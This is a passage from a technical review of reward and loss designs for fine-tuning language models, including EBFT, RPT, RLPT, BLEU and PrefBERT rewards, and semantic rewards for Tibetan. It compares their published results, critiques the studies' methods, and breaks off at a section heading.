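| | Questions: accuracy | Questions: loss | Raw code: accuracy | Raw code: loss | Translation: COMET | Translation: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
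| No fine-tuning | 48.4 | 0.338 | 47.3 | 0.631 | 0.644 | 1.870 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 0.289 | 50.4 | 0.501 | 0.717 | 1.782 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 0.207 | 54.8 | 0.499 | 0.725 | 1.670 |
| SFT, then EBFT | 53.4 | 0.190 | 53.6 | 0.481 | 0.734 | 1.671 |
| RLVR | 53.5 | 0.774 | – | – | 0.697 | 2.454 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 52.4 | 0.389 | – | – | 0.724 | 2.311 |

On code, EBFT clearly beat SFT, and on the programming questions it roughly matched RLVR without using test results. With one randomly sampled answer per question, SFT followed by RLVR scored slightly higher than EBFT, at 52.9% against 51.0%. Python was the only programming language in the training data. In other programming languages, SFT lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%. EBFT's benefit persisted in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

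The translation results are less impressive. EBFT's lead over SFT came from a set of informal Reddit comments, where EBFT scored 0.737 and SFT scored 0.703. On the standard WMT'22 test, SFT was slightly ahead (0.747 against 0.740). Training on BLEU after SFT gave the highest BLEU score (0.195, compared with 0.185 for EBFT after SFT) but a lower COMET score.

No human raters evaluated the outputs, but Jelassi and colleagues published some examples. The RLVR model dropped the negation when it translated "Then there are no more available rooms" into French, while the EBFT model kept it. The EBFT model's translation of "What a way for spring training to end" begins "Quel bonheur" ("What happiness"), though the English does not indicate whether the ending was happy. Jelassi and colleagues list this translation as a success.

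### Why the validation loss is surprising

EBFT achieved a lower exact-token loss than SFT on held-out solutions to programming questions (0.207 against 0.289), which is surprising because SFT minimises that loss directly and EBFT mainly optimises something else. A separate table in the paper gives different values (0.326 and 0.408), but EBFT's is still lower. The token loss added to EBFT seems to account for about half of the gap, since EBFT without it reached about 0.25. On raw code the two methods were practically equal.

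Jelassi and colleagues attribute the result to whitening. In theory, whitened feature matching approximates a measure of distance between distributions that, when they are close, is proportional to the KL divergence that SFT minimises. This could explain why EBFT lowers the loss at all, but hardly why it lowers it further than SFT does. EBFT also used a learning rate five to ten times lower, which may have reduced overfitting, and far more computation. One epoch on the programming questions took about 36 hours with an unoptimised implementation, compared with half an hour for SFT on a single GPU.

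The whitened reward also helps explain the result, because it favours exact reproduction whenever the policy manages it. EBFT is therefore weak evidence for tolerance of paraphrase. A lower exact-token loss means that the policy gives more probability to the references' exact words. RLVR, by contrast, more than doubled this loss on the programming questions while raising accuracy, so a model can move far from the references' wording and still solve more problems.

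Another experiment casts doubt on the role of meaning. When Jelassi and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with a network of random weights, accuracy fell only modestly. A random network has never learned that "mom" and "mother" are related, but it can still recognise texts that share tokens, and this was apparently enough for most of the gain. A more capable feature network, with 7 billion parameters instead of the default 1.5 billion, gave similar results. Omitting the whitening did much more damage than randomising the weights.

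The abstract nonetheless describes the training signal as "dense semantic feedback". The experiments support "dense" better than "semantic". Every short completion receives a graded score, so the policy can learn from attempts that are only partly right. A useful control would reward each eight-token completion for the number of tokens it shares with the reference. If this control did as well as EBFT, similarity of meaning would not be needed to explain the gain.

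EBFT penalizes repetition because the reward would otherwise be just embedding similarity to a single reference. With only that similarity as the reward and no added token loss, validation loss rose during training.

### Predicting an embedding as well as the tokens

LLM-JEPA also uses internal vectors, but does not generate or score rollouts. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), LLM-JEPA treats a text description and the matching code as two views of the same knowledge. The model still trains on the tokens, and an added loss trains it to predict the embedding of one view from that of the other. The survey reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning on NL-RX (descriptions and regular expressions), Spider (questions and database queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The main limitation, according to the survey, is that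 the method needs naturally paired data.

The embedding loss can tolerate different phrasings of a description as long as their vectors lead to the right prediction, but the token loss still trains the model towards the reference's exact words. The embedding loss can also miss differences in meaning that the embeddings fail to represent, such as a reversed comparison in a database query. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) note that strong alignment between the embeddings of the two views does not necessarily make the model's predictions accurate or stable. They store earlier training pairs and train on them again, and report consistent gains over LLM-JEPA.

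### Reinforcement learning on exact continuations

Reinforcement learning can also use the reference text as an answer key. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut off a text at some point, and the model reasons step by step about what comes next before giving a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction's bytes exactly match the beginning of the true continuation and end at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the policy, with eight rollouts per context and no KL penalty.

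If the text continues with "mother called", the predictions "mother" and "mother called" both earn 1, and "mom" earns 0. A prediction that is only missing the space at the start also earns 0. Because the final prediction must match the text exactly, it can't earn the reward with a different meaning, except that a one-word prediction earns as much as a longer one. The reward depends only on this prediction, so the reasoning before it can be worded in any way and can even be false.

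For the prediction itself, RPT is stricter about wording than the exact-token loss. In the earlier example, writers use "mother" 60% of the time and "mom" 40%. A policy that always predicts "mother" gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that matches the writers' proportions, as the exact-token loss trains it to do, gets 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. RPT therefore pushes the policy to always choose the more common word.

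Dong and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They skipped tokens that a small model could easily predict. The trained model correctly predicted 23.8% of the hardest held-out tokens, compared with 20.4% for the original model's ordinary predictions. When the original model reasoned first, it got only 1.4% of these tokens right, so much of the training must have taught it how to do this unusual task. Other versions of the reward, such as checking only the first token, gave comparable results.

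A comparison of RPT with ordinary next-token training suggests that an exact target isn't necessarily harmful. On a set of mathematics problems, the original model scored 51.2 and the RPT model 56.3. Continued next-token training on the same text cut the original model's score to 10.7, and later reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0. Both methods trained the model to predict the exact words of the same solutions. The scores probably differ because the published solutions contain no long reasoning, so ordinary training taught the model to stop reasoning, while RPT let it reason in its own words.

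*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the exact next token as its target, but it gives partial credit by rewarding a passage of reasoning according to how much it raises that token's log-probability. Suppose the true next token is "mother", and the reasoning establishes that the caller is the speaker's female parent. The probability of "mother" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and "mom" gets the remaining 0.4. The reward is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, even though the reasoning hasn't settled which of the two words comes next. Under RPT, the same reasoning would earn nothing if the policy then answered "mom". Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP beat RPT by nearly 4% on a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. They also criticise RPT for relying on models that had already learned to reason.

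### Judging the next sentence by its meaning

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows for paraphrase. The policy reasons and then predicts a whole sentence, given either the preceding text alone or both the preceding text and the sentence after the gap. A judge, instructed to require the same meaning but not the same words, then compares the prediction with the original text and scores it 1 or 0.

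At first, the judge accepted a prediction only if it conveyed exactly the content of the next sentence. This rule was too strict because sentences differ greatly in how much they contain. In mathematical text, one sentence may hold a single formula and another the solution to a whole subproblem. The policy often wrote the content of several sentences at once and received no reward, even if all of it was right. Li and colleagues therefore gave the judge several of the following sentences and had it accept any prediction equivalent to the beginning of that passage. Training became more stable, the policy's responses grew longer, and scores on mathematics improved more than under the strict rule.

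The change relaxed the rule about where a prediction may stop while leaving the required meaning unchanged, but it may have created a loophole. If the passage begins "Combining these results, we find that the integral is zero", the words "Combining these results" may count as a valid beginning and receive the same score as the full sentence, despite omitting its only informative part. The scoring instructions set no minimum length. The longer responses do not rule out this problem, because their length includes the reasoning.

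The judge can accept a reordered clause or a different but equivalent formula, though neither would earn a point under RPT. It may also accept a sentence with a wrong number or a missing negation. Li and colleagues don't name the judge model or report its error rate, so it is unclear how often it makes such mistakes.

Requiring a continuation to mean the same as the reference also excludes reasonable alternatives in open text. After a definition, an author might give an example or prove a theorem, and the judge rejects whichever the author did not choose. Supplying the sentence after the gap reduces this problem, because fewer continuations fit before it.

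### Comparing the gains

Dong et al. and Li et al. both tested their models on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two broad sets of difficult questions. The scores before RLPT come from models that had already gone through SFT on instructions.

| Method and starting model | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after | SuperGPQA before | SuperGPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 36.1 | 39.0 |
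| RLPT, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7 | 36.2 | 15.8 | 19.2 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-4B | 59.7 | 64.8 | 32.3 | 34.3 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 68.3 | 37.8 | 40.1 |

Neither method is consistently better. On MMLU-Pro, RLPT gained more than RPT with both Qwen3 models and less with Llama. On SuperGPQA, RPT's gain of 2.9 points was larger than RLPT's gains with the Qwen3 models.

The comparison between RPT and RLPT can't isolate the effect of tolerance. RPT's model was larger and could already reason well, which left less room for improvement. Its training text was competition mathematics, while RLPT used web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers as well as selected mathematics questions with answers. RPT mostly predicted single tokens, while RLPT predicted whole sentences. Tolerating paraphrases matters little when the task is to predict one symbol in a formula, but without it the reward for predicting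 whole sentences would almost always be zero.

Some of RLPT's gains may also have little to do with knowledge. The Llama model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, rose from 16.7% to 28.3%. Guessing would get 25%, so before RLPT the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The mathematics results are more convincing. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, RLPT raised the Qwen3-4B model's score from 20.6% to 27.2%. RLVR alone raised it to 27.6%, and RLPT followed by RLVR raised it to 29.9%.

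Li and colleagues compared the model before and after RLPT, but did not compare RLPT with further exact-token training on the same text. They also did not test a stricter comparison of wording, such as a minimum BLEU score for each sentence. The only two reward rules they compared both accepted paraphrases, so the results don't show how much accepting paraphrases helped.

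## Open-ended answers: word overlap against learned similarity as the reward

Requests to a chatbot often have many good answers and no final result that a program could check, as when someone asks for an explanation or a letter. In May 2025, Chang and colleagues reported that BLEU worked nearly as well as a large reward model for training on such requests. A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that ROUGE-L and the exact-token loss did clearly worse than a small scorer trained on rated answers. (This Li is not the one behind RLPT.) Yapei Chang is an author of both papers. Their results look contradictory, but the papers used different references, prompts and starting models, which probably explains most of the difference.

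### BLEU with one reference and with two

Suppose a user asks what temperature water boils at, and the reference answer is "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level." One answer, "At sea level, the boiling point of water is 100 degrees Celsius," is a correct paraphrase. Another, "Water boils at 90 degrees Celsius at sea level," copies the reference except for a wrong number. The table gives the share of each answer's word sequences that occur in a reference, ignoring case and punctuation. The last three rows add a second reference, "The boiling point of water at sea level is 100 degrees Celsius."

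| Answer | References | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | one | 7/12 | 4/11 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0.29 |
| Near copy with "90" | one | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.66 |
| Correct paraphrase | two | 12/12 | 9/11 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 0.68 |
| Near copy with "90" | two | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.66 |
| Second reference with "90" in place of "100" | two | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 0.79 |

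The paraphrase has no four-word match with the first reference, so these scores use a common form of smoothing that adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction. The brevity penalty is 1 in every row.

With one reference, the false answer scores more than twice as high as the true one. Adding the second reference raises the paraphrase's score just above the near copy's, because it contains phrases such as "the boiling point of water". Each extra reference makes the reward more tolerant of paraphrase by adding wordings that can earn credit. However, extra references never reduce the matches in a false answer, and they also give credit to the same mistake in other words. The last answer would score 0.24 with the first reference alone, but with both it gets the highest score in the table.

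The problem grows with length. A copy of a 200-word reference with one wrong number would still have a BLEU of about 0.99.

### Agreement with human choices

BLEU can still be useful for comparing two chatbots' answers, which usually differ in much more than one word. Chang and colleagues tested this on 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. Nine other models wrote references for the same prompts, and the answer with the higher BLEU score counted as the winner.

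| How the winner was chosen | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

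The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would put it below the smaller one. With 889 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is close behind in either case.

The quality of the references mattered more than their number. Replacing a very weak model's reference with a strong model's raised agreement by more than 11 points, while going from one strong reference to five added about 2. This may also explain why ROUGE hardly predicted human choices between summaries in 2020, when Reddit users had written the references. A strong model's reference contains information about the right answer, so BLEU only has to measure how closely each candidate matches it. For example, one prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. Of the two answers, people preferred the one with a heading for each language and the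 figure 6.1 billion, both of which matched the reference.

Length accounts for some of the agreement. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Because of the brevity penalty, making an answer 10% longer raises its BLEU by about 50% against a reference 4.5 times its length and by 16% against one 1.6 times its length, even if its matches don't improve. With very long references, ranking answers by BLEU therefore comes close to ranking them by length. The full formula still agreed with people better than either the brevity penalty or the matches alone.

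ROUGE-L and BERTScore matched human judgments about as often as BLEU did when all three used a single reference from Claude. BERTScore's tolerance of synonyms apparently added little here.

BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. In a larger set of 18,219 pairs, its agreement with people came closest to the reward models' on writing and code, and fell well short on mathematical questions. Chang and colleagues attribute the mathematical shortfall to the many ways of writing equivalent expressions, such as "1/2" and "0.5", which are different strings. They then trained mostly on writing-related prompts, so their results there mainly concern the kind of request that suits BLEU.

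### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues drew their training prompts from Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions with answers. From a pool of 50,000, they chose the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written nearly half of the pool's reference answers, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. The researchers then used GRPO to train each model for one pass with eight rollouts per prompt, with either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. In the main experiments, BLEU compared each rollout with only one reference answer.

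The table shows averages over four sets of test prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The Llama model had already gone through SFT on the whole pool, because it could barely handle chat prompts without it.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
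| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

The models clearly learned from BLEU as a reward, whereas random rewards had no effect on one Qwen model and harmed the other. Training with BLEU came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama, but trailed by more on the smaller Qwen model.

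The BLEU reward compares less favourably with the exact-token loss than the paper's main table suggests. That table includes only SFT trained for one pass through the references. An appendix adds SFT with as many update steps as GRPO, which means several passes. This longer SFT did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. An update step doesn't take the same amount of compute in both methods, so no comparison is entirely fair, but these results don't show that matching words in a reward works better than matching them in a loss.

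For a human evaluation, two co-authors who had not previously seen any outputs compared the two 7-billion-parameter GRPO models' answers to 120 prompts. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time and the other 52.5%, counting ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator strictly preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in 47.5% of cases. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The evaluation makes a large loss of quality unlikely but is too small to establish that the models were equally good.

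More surprisingly, training with BLEU matched or beat training with the reward model on factual accuracy, as measured by VeriScore. VeriScore automatically splits an answer into claims, checks each against web search results, and combines the share of supported claims with a measure of whether there are enough of them. On LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 with BLEU, 87.0 with the reward model and 81.6 with one-pass SFT. On questions from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum, the scores were 54.2, 50.5 and 51.4 in the same order. On FreshQA, a set of short questions on current facts, BLEU and the reward model both scored about 60, and SFT scored 45. The BLEU-trained model also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. One plausible reason is that BLEU matches names, dates and figures, whereas a reward model can favour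 an answer for its style.

VeriScore checks individual claims rather than whether the whole answer is right. Asked for the age of the oldest verified living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore rejected the claim about October 2023 but accepted the claims that she "is the world's oldest verified living person" and that she had lived through both world wars.

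### Exact matching in a reward and in a loss

BLEU and the exact-token loss both depend on exact words, but they train the model differently. The token loss raises the probability of the reference, even if the model was very unlikely to write it, which leaves less probability for all other wordings. A BLEU reward only scores answers the model has generated, and GRPO uses those scores only to compare the answers with one another.

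Suppose a group of four rollouts contains the correct paraphrase about boiling water and three nine-word answers that share no words with the reference. With one reference, the paraphrase scores 0.29 and the others each score 0.12, all of it from the smoothing. The paraphrase gets an advantage of +1.73, so the update makes it more probable even though it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. If the near copy with "90" replaces one of the unrelated answers, the near copy gets +1.6 and the paraphrase gets about 0. With the second reference added, each gets about +1.0.

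The harm from matching exact words therefore depends on the model's other rollouts. If most of them miss the point of the question, an overlap score can pick out the ones that answer it and will reward a paraphrase. Once every rollout answers the question, the score mostly ranks them by wording and may favour a false one. The model never has to reproduce the reference exactly, and for an answer of several hundred words it practically never will.

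The trained models' outputs are consistent with this account. After training on BLEU, 27.1% of the larger Qwen model's answers and 51.6% of the smaller one's began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references did. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency already in the models. Training on BLEU also did not hurt performance on creative tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7 on them, compared with 67.2 after training with the reward model and 60.4 after one-pass SFT.

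Translation researchers had trained models on BLEU ten years earlier. In 2025, however, the starting models could already write fluent answers, so training with a crude score selected from better answers.

### PrefBERT: a small scorer trained on ratings

Li and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 29,500 prompts from three sources. The reference answers averaged 185 words. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Alpaca contains a 2022 OpenAI model's answers to generated instructions. LongForm pairs existing documents, mostly from the web, with prompts that a model wrote to fit them.

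The scorer, PrefBERT, is an encoder with 150 million parameters. It takes the reference and the answer as one joined text, so it can compare them word by word, unlike an encoder that turns each into a separate vector. The training set had 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a quality rating s from 1 to 5. PrefBERT learns to predict (s − 1)/4 by minimising the squared error. Its prediction, a number between 0 and 1, is the reward in GRPO.

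The other rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model that scores an answer without a reference answer. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5 on about 3,300 test prompts. Four of the authors also rated the larger models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written each one.

| | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B | GPT-4 rating, 3B | Human rating, 3B | Words per answer, 3B |
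|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated both models lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore than before, and SFT lowered the larger model's rating even further. Training with PrefBERT or the reward model raised the ratings substantially. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PrefBERT was rated slightly higher than Qwen's own 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 3.69.

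The human ratings show a smaller difference between word overlap and the learned scorer. ROUGE-L averaged 3.31 and PrefBERT 3.36, both above the starting model. PrefBERT had a clearer lead in the share of answers rated 4 or 5, with 51.0% against 41.7%. But some of the published figures must be wrong. PrefBERT's averages on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.60 and 3.50, so its overall average can't be 3.36, and its share of high ratings has the same problem. If the separate figures are right, its lead over ROUGE-L is about 0.2 to 0.3 points. Either way, the human ratings don't confirm that training on ROUGE-L made the model worse.

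The raters marked the reward model's version down for length. Its answers had reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60 of training. GPT-4 still rated it highest of the trained models.

Li and colleagues also note that the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and suggest that the signal was too weak. The small range can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. More likely, the score differences among good answers mostly reflected chance overlaps in wording.

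Part of PrefBERT's advantage came from presentation. The model trained with PrefBERT used formatting such as lists and headings in 81% of answers, compared with 22% for the model trained with ROUGE-L, and annotators often described such answers as more readable. One published example of good instruction following is an answer from the PrefBERT-trained model that describes Jagadeesh Kanna as the founder of an online furniture company, while the reference describes him as a film actor. PrefBERT had the reference as an input during training, but that evidently didn't ensure that the model's answers to new prompts would agree with it.

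### Why the two results differ

The quality of the references is probably the main reason. In the June study, SFT on the references lowered the larger model's GPT-4 rating by a full point, so the model's own answers must have been better by that standard. The rating fell from 3.90 to 2.19 on the Reddit questions but only from 3.75 to 3.32 on Alpaca, where a model had written the references. Rewarding a model for resembling poor answers will tend to make its answers worse, however well the reward detects paraphrases. In the May study, by contrast, SFT on the references improved every model.

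BERTScore's results support this explanation. In the June study, it did about as badly as ROUGE-L even though it tolerates synonyms. Chang and colleagues got 44.2 with either BERTScore or BLEU as the reward, using five references per prompt. In both studies, then, comparing vectors instead of words made little difference. PrefBERT did better because it had learned which answers got high ratings, and the reward model, which used no reference, did equally well by GPT-4's standard. This suggests that the improvement comes more from learning what raters value than from tolerating paraphrase.

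The main experiments in both studies used one reference per prompt, so the number of references explains less than one might expect. Chang and colleagues also varied the references for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts. The model scored 45.3 with the original Tulu 3 references and 44.2 with five references per prompt. With single references from other models, it scored 42.9 (o4-mini), 42.4 (Claude), 41.9 (Llama), 41.2 (DeepSeek) and 34.6 (Gemini). Using five references was safer than using one from any of these models, but no better than using one good reference. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512, and using them produced almost no improvement over the untrained model.

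The choice of prompts had a large effect. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU reached 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for those with the highest initial BLEU, which was slightly below the untrained model. The reward model did not depend on hard prompts in this way. This is probably because, as in the boiling-water example, an untrained base model sometimes fails to answer at all, and BLEU easily separates such an output from a relevant one. For example, when asked for headlines about a discovery in bio-energy, the Qwen model wrote about a table of fruit, with some Python code and a little Korean. The June study used no such selection and started from models that already followed instructions, so it mostly used ROUGE-L to rank reasonable answers.

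Word-overlap rewards also did worse with smaller models. Training with ROUGE-L lowered the GPT-4 rating of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.59 and that of the 3-billion-parameter model by 0.22. In the May study, BLEU trailed the reward model by more when used to train a 3-billion-parameter model than a 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models may make better use of an imperfect score, but neither group trained a model above 8 billion parameters.

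Finally, the competing reward models affected answer length differently. In the June study, training with the reward model produced answers nearly four times as long as the starting model's. In the May study, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model wrote shorter answers than the one trained with BLEU, averaging 554 tokens against 686. Both studies used a language model as the main judge, and the disagreement over long answers in the June study shows how much such a judge can affect the ranking.

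### Later tests of overlap and similarity

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 random prompts with reference answers from GPT-4o-mini and averaged the results over five sets of open-ended prompts. The BLEU reward raised the score from 11.6 to 31.6, while random rewards raised it only to 12.6. SFT on the same prompts reached 36.3 and a reward model 37.3. BLEU therefore does improve the model, but its near parity with a reward model did not replicate. The random choice of prompts may explain this, since BLEU depended heavily on hard prompts in the May study. Jiang and colleagues were also proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the BLEU baseline.

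BLEU appealed partly because it takes very little compute. Chang and colleagues found it up to 48 times faster than their smaller reward model. But generating rollouts takes up most of each training step, and in the 2026 experiments a step with BLEU was only 7% shorter than one with a reward model.

Their own reward matches only the words that carry the content. A language model lists the key points of a reference and picks keywords for each, about 15% of the text in total. The score for each key point is the length of the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, divided by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. The content reward is the average of these scores. Suppose the key points about boiling water are the temperature, with the keywords "water" and "100 degrees", and the condition, with "sea level". The correct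 paraphrase gets 1.0 and the near copy with "90" gets 0.75, which reverses BLEU's ranking. A second, equally weighted reward uses small programs to check style, such as length and formatting.

With both rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 39.8, the best result in the comparison. The keyword reward still gives no credit for synonyms of keywords, but it doesn't constrain the other 85% of the wording. Tests on the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that this freedom helps. Randomly chosen keywords with the same style checks gave 27.0, compared with 23.8 for BLEU and 31.1 for the full method, though the style checks account for part of the improvement over BLEU. Counting keywords in any order cut the score to 17.8 because the model padded its answers to include more of them.

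As in the May study, extra references in training brought little benefit. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.7 with one reference and 31.1 with three.

The same experiments also illustrate the difference between a loss and a reward. The SFT model's answers had higher BLEU against the references than those of the model trained on keywords on the training prompts, but lower BLEU on new prompts. Through the exact-token loss, the SFT model had learned the wording of particular references, which did not help it come closer to unseen ones.

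Evidence on embedding similarity is mixed. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, with tutors' explanations as references. A separate reward checked the final answer. Three language models compared the explanations in pairs, which gave each version of the model an Elo rating, as used in chess. The version trained with embedding similarity as the reward scored 1554, the one that combined it with ROUGE-L 1542, the one with ROUGE-L alone 1507, and the one with a prompted judge 1481. The embedding version would be expected to beat the ROUGE-L version in about 57% of comparisons. Pappone and colleagues rescaled the embedding reward to cover most of the range from 0 to 1, and added all the rewards without weights. If ROUGE-L varied less, it had less influence on the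 total, so the comparison may partly reflect the scaling.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a less favourable result for learned similarity, on a task where a model has to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. DPO on pairs chosen by BERTScore barely changed that score and slightly lowered measures of how much gist and detail the reconstructions kept. DPO on pairs chosen by a judge improved both measures, even though BERTScore fell.

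Developers in 2026 often combine several signals or give word overlap a minor role. For open-ended questions, the reward in *EAPO* (2026) adds ROUGE-L to a learned relevance score, a judge's assessment of the reasoning and a format check. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write peer reviews by rewarding similarity to a human review, as measured by a learned 7-billion-parameter model, and uses BLEU and ROUGE only as secondary diagnostics. Other methods don't use a reference text. In *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge follows a list of criteria to compare a model's rollouts with one another in repeated tournaments. This method beat the strongest alternative reward by 4.52 points on a test of long research reports.

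A better match with human choices doesn't guarantee a better reward. In the May study, combining BLEU with the reward model gave higher agreement than either alone, but the model trained on the combination scored 43.9, below the 45.3 for BLEU alone. One reason may be that GRPO uses only the reward differences within a group of rollouts, which overall agreement doesn't measure. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts how often a judge gives two rollouts the same reward. If six of eight rollouts get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the update can't favour one of the six over another. BLEU hardly ever produces ties on long answers, so GRPO nearly always has a ranking to learn from, even when that ranking reflects only word choice.

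## Learning a new language or domain without losing old skills

Training a model on something new can damage abilities it already had. Fine-tuning changes weights that all tasks share, so a model fine-tuned on function calls may get worse at arithmetic. Researchers call this forgetting, or an alignment tax when the damage comes from training meant to make the model more useful.

Unfamiliar wording in the references may be one cause of forgetting. The exact-token loss pushes hardest on low-probability reference tokens. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that these tokens cause much of the forgetting, because learning them requires changes that disrupt the model's earlier behaviour. If so, a reference could cause forgetting even when the model could already give the answer in other words, and an objective that accepts those words should cause less of it.

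### A similarity reward for Tibetan

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Tibetan in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. (This is not the Zhang of the synonym-set work.) They trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and, separately, to write headlines for Tibetan news articles.

Training starts with SFT on 5,000 examples for two epochs. This cold start teaches the model to produce usable text in the right script. Without it, the reward would have almost no usable rollouts to compare. GRPO then runs for one epoch on the remaining data, about 90,000 sentence pairs for translation, with eight rollouts per prompt.

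As with SimiLe in translation, the main reward is the cosine s between the vectors of the output and the reference. The encoder is a multilingual model with extra Tibetan training, which Zhang and colleagues trained further on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs and then froze. The reward ignores similarity up to a threshold τ:

R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

With a threshold of 0.70, a similarity of 0.85 earns a reward of 0.50. Zhang and colleagues base the threshold, τ, on the level the model reaches after the cold start, but don't publish its value. The threshold keeps training from amplifying small differences between poor outputs. Suppose four rollouts have similarities of 0.60, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.85. Their rewards are 0, 0, 0.17 and 0.50, and their GRPO advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. With the raw similarities as rewards, the advantages would be −1.31, −0.44,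 +0.33 and +1.41, so the update would penalize the output at 0.60 more than the one at 0.68, though both are poor. If all four rollouts were above the threshold, the threshold would make no difference to this term, because GRPO rescales each group's scores.

The second term checks the script. A multilingual encoder can give a high score to a sentence that mixes Tibetan and Chinese, so R_lang is 1 if the output keeps to the right language and 0 if it mixes them. The total is

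R = 1.5 × R_sim + 1.0 × R_lang

The formula only adds the language check to the reward, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a hard constraint. With τ at 0.70, a mixed-language sentence with a similarity of 0.95 gets a reward of 1.25, while an unrelated sentence in the right language gets 1.0.

The language check was still essential. Without it, a reward combining BLEU and embedding similarity gave an average similarity to the references of only 0.23. Embedding similarity with the check gave 0.72, BLEU with the check gave 0.64, and all three together gave 0.62. The comparison is biased towards the embedding reward, because the scores measure the same kind of similarity that it optimises. Adding a reward for length did not improve the translations and lowered the score on an old skill by about 2 points.

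### Less forgetting, but also less learning

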